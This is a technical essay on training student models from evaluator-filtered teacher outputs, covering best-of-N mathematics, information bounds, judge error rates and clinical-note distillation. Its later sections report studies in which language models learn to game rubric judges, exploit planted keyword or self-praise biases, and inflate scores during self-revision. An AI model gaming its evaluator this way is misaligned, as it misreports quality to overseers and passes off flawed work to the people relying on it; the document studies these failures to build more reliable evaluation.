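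Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a proof checker, with a model of 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning without a penalty greatly increased the chance of proving a theorem on the first attempt, but with 16 attempts the original model did better than the trained one. On one theorem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. A training objective closer to SFT's direction gave the best results at 256 attempts but improved first attempts less. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning's direction produced a single style of solution, while SFT's produced several. The clinic's student has only one attempt, so it gains little from variety, and preserving variety may make it somewhat less accurate.

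### Best-of-N with graded scores

Best-of-N also changes the proportions among good outputs, because it uses the scores to rank them. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the best of $N$ drafts is $y$ with probability

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

The first term is the probability that all $N$ drafts score no higher than $y$, and the second removes the cases in which they all score lower. Suppose the judge slightly prefers bullet points.

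| Note | Teacher | Rejection sampling | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the allergy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.19 | under 0.001 |
| Good, full sentences | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Good, bullet points | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

With 16 drafts, the chosen note still omits the allergy 19% of the time, because sometimes all 16 drafts omit it. With 100 drafts, the student usually writes in the style the judge slightly prefers. A judge that scored both good notes equally and broke ties at random would preserve their 4 to 1 ratio.

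Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, rewrite the formula as

$$\pi_N(y) = \pi(y)\, F(y)^{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right]^{i-1}.$$

The sum corrects for drafts that repeat and always lies between 1 and $N$. From this they show that best-of-N is the exact optimum of a reinforcement-learning problem with a penalty of weight $1/(N-1)$ and a reward close to $\log F(y)$. The reward depends only on an output's rank, so rescaling the judge's scores doesn't change it. It also rises more from avoiding bad outputs than from finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 2.3 bits, while moving from the median to the top adds 1 bit.

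BOND trains a model to produce the best-of-N distribution in one attempt. In a summarisation experiment with $N = 8$, a model trained only by SFT on the selected outputs produced lower-ranked summaries than one trained with an equal mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that imitation alone misses part of the benefit of search that a model could learn.

How far does best-of-N move the teacher? If drafts almost never repeat and all have different scores, a draft's rank $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence, in natural-log units, is then the average of $\ln(N u^{N-1})$ over that density:

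$$\ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/N$. For $N = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$, or about 2.65 bits. A rejection sampler that accepted only the top sixteenth of drafts would move the teacher further, by 4 bits, since best-of-16 sometimes returns a draft from below that level.

This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers often treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that $N$ drafts are unlikely to include a repeat, which should hold for most long notes. In the three-note example, where repeats are common, the true divergence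 for 16 drafts is 2.1 bits. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $N$ drafts beats a single draft, by the evaluator's score, at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. For 16 drafts that limit is 94%, a large gain for a fairly small divergence.

### Sharpening and the need for coverage

If the teacher judges its own outputs, selection can only use preferences the teacher already has. Huang and colleagues study a very simple version of this case, in which the judge's score is the probability the model assigns to a whole response. In the process they call *sharpening*, training moves probability onto responses that the model already rates highly. In the three-note example, it would move nearly all the probability onto the note that omits the allergy. Sharpening helps only where a model's most likely responses are better than its typical ones.

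Huang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones on every combination of model and task they examined. They then drew 50 responses to each question, kept the likeliest and fine-tuned on it. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by a relative 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school mathematics, compared with always choosing the likeliest next token. These figures use the best checkpoint from each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Selecting by probability can also make answers worse, as it did when GPT-3.5 answered grade-school questions and the likeliest response was chosen from a larger sample, because short responses have higher probability and leave out the reasoning.

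The theory concerns how many samples sharpening needs. Let $y^*(x)$ be the model's likeliest response to prompt $x$. A trained model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if it gives this response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of samples it takes to draw the likeliest response once. The hardest prompts dominate this average. If that response has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, $C$ is 501.

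Huang and colleagues consider methods that draw the same number of responses to every prompt and read off their probabilities. They prove that, in the worst case, any such method needs a total number of samples of at least about

$$\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2 \,(1 + \log (C/\epsilon))},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. For a fixed $\delta$, SFT on best-of-N samples comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. A variant that adjusts the number of responses to each prompt can beat the limit, because its total grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. The guarantee for SFT assumes that the student can represent the best-of-N distribution, which may not be true of a student much smaller than its teacher. With an outside evaluator and rejection sampling, the average of $1/a(x)$ has a similar role, since it is the expected number of drafts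 per prompt.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the dependence on coverage by itself. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for a version without deliberate exploration still depends on a coverage condition. The exception is an algorithm with a bonus for trying responses whose value is uncertain, used on models with a helpful structure. Their example is a model in which

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\langle \phi(x,y),\, \theta \rangle},$$

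where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known features of the response and $\theta$ a list of $d$ weights. The probabilities of a modest number of responses then carry information about $\theta$, and therefore about responses that nobody has sampled. If the likeliest response is ahead of the runner-up by a clear margin, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with $d$. SFT can need exponentially many, because it has to draw the likeliest response by chance before it can learn from it.

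Huang and colleagues call the example stylised, since anyone who knew $\theta$ could sharpen the model just by scaling up $\theta$. It is also unclear how much current practice benefits from this kind of exploration. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning on language models hardly explores and relies on the breadth of earlier training to supply good attempts.

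### How many bits an accepted output carries

Baseten argues for training on gold outputs because they carry much more information than rewards. A binary reward gives at most one bit per attempt, however long the output is. A gold output of $T$ tokens gives the student a target at every position, so Baseten estimates that it carries on the order of $T$ bits about the ideal behaviour. For outputs of about 1,000 tokens, Baseten expects reinforcement learning to need at least ten times as many judge calls as training on gold outputs.

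*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same comparison to explain why reinforcement learning can work with few trainable parameters. In one of its experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's smallest standard adapter has 3 million parameters, which are added to the model and trained while the rest of it stays fixed. Reinforcement learning with that adapter did as well as training the whole model.

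The one-bit limit on a binary reward is correct. But the figure of $T$ bits measures the student's surprisal on the gold text, and for rejection-sampled outputs very little of that surprisal is information about the evaluator. The following bound, which is new and unpublished, makes this precise.

Suppose an observer knows the teacher's distribution $\pi$ but not which evaluator $E$, out of many possible ones, filtered its outputs. The information that one accepted output $Y$ gives about $E$ is the mutual information $I(E;Y)$. This equals the average divergence of $\pi_A$ from $m$, the mixture of accepted outputs over all the possible evaluators. Replacing $m$ with any other fixed distribution can only increase that average, and choosing $\pi$ gives

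$$I(E;Y) = \mathbb{E}_E\, D(\pi_A \,\|\, m) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_E\, D(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{a}\right].$$

If every possible evaluator accepts 5% of drafts, an accepted note reveals at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, about which evaluator accepted it. The limit is the same for a note of 50 tokens and one of 5,000. The closest published relative is a formula in *bits per sample*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for questions with a single right answer. A model that gives the right answer probability $p$ learns $-\log_2 p$ bits from seeing it, but from a pass or fail verdict at most

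$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The table shows both limits for rejection sampling. The last column is the limit for one verdict times the average number of drafts needed to find an accepted one.

| Acceptance rate | One accepted output | One verdict | All verdicts in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit | 2.0 bits |
| 5% | 4.3 bits | 0.29 bits | 5.7 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.011 bits | 11.4 bits |

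At a 5% acceptance rate, the advantage of a gold output over a single reward is therefore about 15 to 1 when both carry as much information as they can, instead of 1,000 to 1. Even this ratio leaves out the 20 drafts that the search needs on average. A learner that saw all 20 drafts with their verdicts could receive up to 5.7 bits, more than the gold output can carry, because the rejected drafts also provide information about what the evaluator accepts.

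The rest of the text informs the student only about the model that wrote it. If $s$ is the student's distribution before training, the most that training can lower its average loss on a gold output is

$$D(\pi_A \,\|\, s) = \log_2 \frac{1}{a} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi(y)}{s(y)}\right].$$

The first term comes from the evaluator's selection, and the second from the difference between teacher and student. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the second term is zero. A 500-token note might then contain hundreds of bits of surprise, but at a 5% acceptance rate training could remove only 4.3 of them. The rest come from the teacher's arbitrary choices among acceptable wordings, which the student can't learn to predict. When the teacher is a stronger model, the second term can be large and very useful, since it includes medical knowledge and skill in organising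 a note. It also includes the teacher's stylistic habits and the mistakes the evaluator misses.

The same argument limits best-of-16 to 2.65 bits per output, but it doesn't limit revision to $\log_2(1/a)$. The teacher gets some of the criteria from the judge's comments and can include that information in the revised note. Baseten's loop may therefore put more information about the evaluator into each note than rejection sampling could. The amount depends on the comments, so a longer note doesn't necessarily contain more.

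Even at 4.3 bits each, 25,000 notes could carry about 108,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, which is much more than it takes to write down ten criteria. The harder problem may be separating those bits from everything else in the text. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) argues that SFT provides no way to separate the features that got a gold output accepted from the rest, so the model has to absorb them all. In reinforcement learning, features that affect the reward are reinforced consistently over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant ones tend to cancel.

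Morris and colleagues tested the idea by training very few parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with SFT. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95% and 84%. However, the SFT answers came from outside the model, not from its own accepted outputs, and the researchers note that training on a model's own outputs may behave differently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a similar argument about signal and noise and asserts that SFT on a model's own successes does worse than reinforcement learning, but reports no experiment.

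Baseten's results also suggest that gold notes leave out useful information about the evaluator. In its later method, each transcript appears twice in the training data, once with the gold note alone and once with a short rule before the note, such as an instruction to include only diagnoses the clinician stated. A small model writes these rules from the judge's criticism. After training on 25,000 examples, students scored 72 to 83% on the two clinical tasks, compared with 66 to 78% for students trained on gold notes alone. Most of the gain remained when the student wrote the note directly, since writing out a rule first added only a point or two. Some of the gain may come from training on every gold note twice.

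## How evaluator errors enter the accepted outputs

The number of wrong notes in the training set depends on both the judge's error rates and how often the teacher gets the task right.

### The precision ceiling

Let $p$ be the chance that one draft is correct. The true-positive rate $t$ is the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct draft, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On each attempt, the teacher writes a correct draft that passes with probability $tp$ and a wrong draft that passes with probability $f(1-p)$. The total chance of acceptance is

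$$s = tp + f(1-p).$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a search of $N$ drafts ends with a correct one:

$$S_N = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the probability that the evaluator accepts at least one draft. The fraction is the *precision*, the share of accepted drafts that are correct. As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches a ceiling equal to the precision,

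$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

Take a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$. On transcripts where the teacher is right 20% of the time, 82% of accepted notes are correct. Where the teacher is right 2% of the time, only 27% are. The judge is no worse on the hard transcripts, but there it reads 49 wrong drafts for every correct one, and 5% of 49 is about two and a half false acceptances. The hardest prompts therefore get the worst gold outputs. The same formula in terms of odds is

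$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{t}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p},$$

so this judge multiplies the odds by 18. To reach 90% precision at $p = 0.02$, it would have to multiply them by 441, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.2%.

The limit on drafts affects a training set's precision only by changing which transcripts get in. Suppose half the clinic's transcripts have $p = 0.2$ and half have $p = 0.02$.

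| Drafts allowed | Transcripts that get a note | Accepted notes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 69% |
| 8 | 64% | 64% |
| 64 | 99% | 55% |

Making more attempts at hard prompts corrects the bias toward easy ones, but most of the notes this adds are wrong. The number of drafts needed to pass is a warning sign that takes no extra work to record. In this example, a note that passes on the first draft is correct 69% of the time, compared with 32% for one that passes on the twentieth.

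False positives also make a search look cheap. At $p = 0.02$ it needs 15 drafts on average, against 56 for a judge with the same $t$ and no false positives. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the benefit of the search depends on $t - f$. Rearranging the precision formula gives

$$\text{precision} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s},$$

which is the generation-verification gap for an evaluator that only accepts or rejects. When $t$ equals $f$, the gap is zero and the search achieves nothing.

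Real error rates change with difficulty, and not always in the same direction. Iyengar found that a language model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would mean fewer false positives on hard ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Rejecting 49% of correct answers corresponds to $t = 0.51$, which in the example lowers precision at $p = 0.02$ from 27% to 17%.

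### Which way different evaluators err

Two evaluators with the same overall accuracy can produce very different training sets, because only false positives put wrong outputs into the data. A false negative leads to extra drafts or a lost prompt. The table applies the precision formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for mathematics.

| Evaluator | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Precision at $p = 0.2$ | Precision at $p = 0.02$ |
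|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 90% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 61% | 2% | 88% | 38% |
| Language-model verifier | 84% | 34% | 38% | 5% |

The reward model rejects two in five correct answers, but it would still give much cleaner data than the language model. This comparison is rough because the two were measured on different sets of answers, and the wrong answers used to test the reward model were artificial corruptions.

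The pattern in the table is common but not universal. Answer checkers mostly reject too much, usually because a correct answer has an unexpected format, while language models mostly accept too much. Test suites for code also tend to accept too much. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of samples that a longer suite rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of those were wrong. Chen and colleagues found that suites written by models reject too much. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote as repairs rejected the reference solution. A proof checker reliably verifies proofs of the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. One system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them reached only 84.5% precision. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether an evaluator accepts or rejects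 too much depends on what it checks and who built it.

The share of wrong answers that pass, $f$, also depends on the teacher. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, and found that the share of wrong programs passing the basic tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A better teacher therefore may not improve precision. Raising $p$ from 20% to 50% quadruples the odds of a correct draft, but if $f$ rises from 5% to 20%, precision stays at 82%. For evaluators that give a score, resetting the threshold can help. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to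 reset, so a developer who changes the teacher has to measure the error rates again.

### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

If judges made independent mistakes, the clinic could buy precision by adding more of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

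$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth $1/0.39$, or 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

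Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli emphasises how far this is below the 99.99% that independence predicts, but 91% is still a real improvement on 72% for someone building a training set, who can discard the outputs on which the judges disagree. Here that would mean discarding 68% of the items, probably including most of the hard ones. The result also may not carry over to rubric grading, because the judges were labelling sentences and people disagreed about many of the items.

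A majority vote can lower precision. Suppose 60% of wrong notes have a subtle flaw that each judge misses 75% of the time, and the other 40% have flaws that each judge misses 5% of the time. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong notes. Most members of a large panel miss a subtle flaw, so the panel accepts nearly every note that has one, or about 60% of wrong notes. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

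Both outcomes appear in Iyengar's data, which include verdicts from eight judges. On the MATH500 competition questions, a third of wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised false acceptances by 5% and true acceptances by 3%, and the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the ceiling from 57% to 64%. The clinic could probably find out which case it is in by labelling a few hundred verdicts.

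### Wrong verdicts from a rubric judge

Rubrics add a second source of error because their list of criteria can be incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured wrong verdicts and missing criteria separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

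Before training, they compared candidate judges with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model. The figures below are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly denied | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
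| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are different from $f$, the share of unmet criteria that the evaluator credits, and $1-t$, the share of met criteria that it doesn't credit. If the untrained model's answers truly met about 30% of the medical criteria, roughly what they found in a later analysis, GPT-4o-mini's $f$ would be about 15%, and nearly a third of the credits it gave would be wrong.

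The researchers then tracked an *exploitation rate* during training. Every 25 steps, they used 300 test questions to find the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It also rose by about 25 points in runs with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On the HealthBench benchmark, the medical model peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

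Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of roughly equal size:

- In 36% of cases the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them. A clinical judge might pass "each drug with its dose" when one of two drugs has no dose.
- In 35% the judge treated something implied as if the text stated it, as when a note avoids penicillin without recording the allergy.
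- In 29% the judge accepted something related but less specific, such as "follow up soon" for a follow-up date.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A third of all the errors came from passing an "A and B" criterion when only one part was met, so splitting compound criteria looks like an easy improvement.

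The panel also consists of models. Against human experts, its members had macro-F1 scores (which average accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 79 to 81, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80. The strong judge was therefore about as good as the panel, and some of the apparent exploitation of this judge may be the panel's error. Panel error less easily explains the weak judge's rise from 39% to 65%.

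That rise also comes from reinforcement learning, where each update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the judge credited. A fixed teacher doesn't adapt to the judge, so for one round of filtering, the error rates before training are a better guide than the 65%.

Errors also compound in filtering, because a gold note needs ten positive verdicts. Suppose the teacher meets each criterion 70% of the time, and the judge credits 99% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones, independently across criteria. A credited criterion is then truly met about 95.9% of the time, but a note with ten credits meets all ten criteria only about 65% of the time.

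### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long.

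The rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. An analysis of 12,956 criteria found that 90.2% of the weight was on including a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and 8.6% was on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't reweight the criteria to test whether the weighting caused the difference.

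Another reason for caution about the 78.4% is that the judges in the comparison without rubrics were told to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This standard penalised exactly what the rubrics left out. Most physicians would probably share it, but no physicians compared the answers.

Filtering doesn't change how often notes break an unlisted requirement if breaking it is unrelated to meeting the listed ones. Suppose the clinic forgot to require that a note record which ear hurts, and the teacher omits this in 10% of notes regardless of what else they contain. Then 10% of the gold notes will omit it too. Filtering does harm only when notes that meet the listed criteria are more likely to break the unlisted one, as when longer notes cover more criteria but also contain more unsupported claims. Even then, choosing the best of six drafts,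 as Li and colleagues did for RubricHub, can make any given text at most six times as likely. Reinforcement learning with a small penalty has no comparable limit, so a filtered dataset should show a milder version of the problem, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test one.

### Errors among the highest scores

A judge that scores nearly every draft accurately can still choose badly if its rare mistakes are top scores. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge wrongly give it a perfect score, above every draft without the phrase. The highest-scoring draft will contain the phrase 1.6% of the time when chosen from 16 drafts, about 10% of the time from 100, and more than 99% of the time from 5,000.

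Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the general pattern well known in 2022. They used one model as a stand-in for human preferences, which let them measure "true" quality, and selected outputs using the scores of a second model that imitated the first. As the selection got stronger, the second model's score kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

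Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can behave this way however good the teacher is. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the teacher's ordinary drafts, and let $C$ measure how much more probability a better model would put on good answers than the teacher does. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true quality that best-of-N loses relative to that better model is at most about

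$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constant factors. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a good draft is more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows, because choosing among $N$ drafts can make a rare error up to $N$ times as likely. For some combinations of teacher and reward model the loss really does grow like the second term, so an average error that looks harmless doesn't guarantee a safe value of $N$.

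In experiments on grade-school mathematics, Huang and colleagues used reward models to choose the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Compared with a single attempt, this best-of-N selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms with the weakest reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and raised it by 12% and 13% with reward models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers also designed a selection method that limits how far the chosen answers can move from Phi-3-Mini's usual ones. With the weakest reward model, this method raised accuracy by about 1% over a single attempt, which is within the margin of error. With the better ones, it mostly performed about as well as best-of-N. Builders of training sets usually draw between 6 and 30 answers, and a loss of this kind is much less likely at that scale.

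Choosing the top score also changes the precision ceiling. Iyengar shows that as $N$ grows, the relevant precision becomes that of the highest-scoring outputs, which can be better or worse than the average over everything the evaluator accepts. On MATH500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many evaluators gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% achieved with a single judge call.

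Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much errors in the highest scores matter in reinforcement learning. They keep the distribution of scores fixed and vary only which outputs get which scores. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, an output with score $u$, between 0 and 1, gets weight $e^{u/\beta}$ in training. For $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the total weight and the bottom half less than 1%. A reward model can therefore rank most outputs wrongly and still be useful if it ranks the best ones correctly.

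Zhang and colleagues studied only reinforcement learning, but their conclusion also applies to best-of-N. The draft the judge scores highest out of 16 falls in the top tenth of its scores 81% of the time and almost never in the bottom half. With plain rejection sampling, the order among accepted outputs makes no difference, so the judge's errors matter only when they put an output on the wrong side of the threshold.

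Zhang and colleagues respond by adding rubric criteria that distinguish between top answers, much as RubricHub does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions against each version of the rubrics. Its win rate against a stronger Qwen model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 22.4% with rubrics refined by comparing two good answers, 26.5% after comparing two excellent answers, and 34.4% after comparing four varied pairs of excellent answers. These win rates may be too high because GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the wins, but the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

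### Revision against the judge's comments

In blind sampling, an error in the judge affects the accepted outputs only when the teacher happens to write something that triggers it. In a revision loop, the judge's comments can also reveal the error to the teacher. For example, if the judge fails a note for "insufficient clinical reasoning" but would pass it for containing the words "clinical reasoning", the teacher may well add those words to the next version.

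In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a rubric judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after between 68 and 478 steps. It learned sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, for example, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. In the other two settings the model never exploited the bias, possibly because it so rarely produced the rewarded feature.

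The researchers also told the untrained model what the biased judge rewarded. Its outputs fit that description in at least 95% of trials for three of the four biases, and in 66% for the fourth, a strict format. If a judge's comments reveal its bias as clearly, one revision could therefore have the same effect as hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed the effect in a revision loop without any training. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each, using scores and comments from a second copy of itself that had the same rubric. Human graders with backgrounds in the humanities scored every version. The second copy's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human graders found continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With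 GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising again by the end. Both models are now old, and open-ended essay scores leave more room for inflation than a check for an allergy does.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation open with empty boilerplate full of them. The judge had agreed with people on 80% of the cases used to tune it, but agreement on the full set was 51.9%.

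None of these experiments compares a loop with blind sampling for the same number of drafts. Gupta and Joshi describe the closest measurement, an audit of coding tasks in which an attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could iterate, but some of that increase would come from extra attempts alone.

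Revision finds evaluator errors faster than sampling does, but it also repairs real faults, so revised notes aren't necessarily worse than sampled ones. The precision formula still applies if $p$ becomes the chance that a revised note is correct. If revision raised this chance from 2% to 20% on the hard transcripts and $f$ stayed at 5%, precision would rise from 27% to 82%, and $f$ would have to reach 61% to cancel the gain. Revision is more dangerous when the teacher can't repair the real fault, for instance because the transcript never gives the dose, since a revised note can then pass only by exploiting an evaluator error.

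Pan and colleagues also found that the inflated scores came from the judge that had taken part in the revisions. Another copy of the same model, shown one essay at a time without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also stopped being statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Gemini both writes and grades in Baseten's loop, so a sensible addition would be one more grading call per accepted note that includes only the transcript, the rubric and the note.

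## How trained students compare with their teachers

Few experiments report all four scores. Most compare the evaluator's score for the student's single attempt with some baseline, and the result means little unless the baseline is clear. A student that beats another student trained on worse data may still score far below its teacher's first draft.

### Clinical notes

In its tests on dental and emergency-department notes, Baseten also trained Qwen3-32B on Gemini's unrevised notes. These students scored 52 to 56% on the two tasks, compared with 66 to 78% for students trained on revised notes and 72 to 83% for those given *rationale-guided training*, which adds short rules drawn from the judge's criticism.

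The student and the training settings were the same throughout, so the better notes probably caused the improvement. Baseten also estimates how many examples a student needs to improve its score by 25%. Training on unrevised notes required six to seven times as many examples as training on revised notes, and more than ten times as many as rationale-guided training. Baseten acknowledges that these ratios leave out the computation used for grading and revising.

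These results show that searched notes make better training data than unsearched ones. They don't show a student beating its teacher, because neither experiment includes a score for Gemini. The 52 to 56% scores are from Qwen students that imitated Gemini, and Gemini's own notes may have scored higher or lower.

A related article, Baseten's *Outperforming frontier models on emergency medicine documentation*, does give the teacher's score. The system it describes summarises a conversation under 16 headings, then merges the summary with a physical-exam template to produce a chart. The Qwen student scored 67.2% on the summaries and 84.8% on the charts, against 47.2% and 63.6% for Gemini, its teacher. The student was especially good at editing templates, scoring 94% against Gemini's 58%. For a patient with a racing heart, for example, it had to delete "regular rate, regular rhythm" and keep "no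 murmurs".

These percentages are averages over five evaluators, so a chart that fails one of the five still scores 80%. If charts failed each evaluator equally often and independently, the student's average of 84.8% would mean that 44% of its charts passed all five, compared with 10% of Gemini's. Without that assumption, the student's figure could be anywhere from 24% to 85%.

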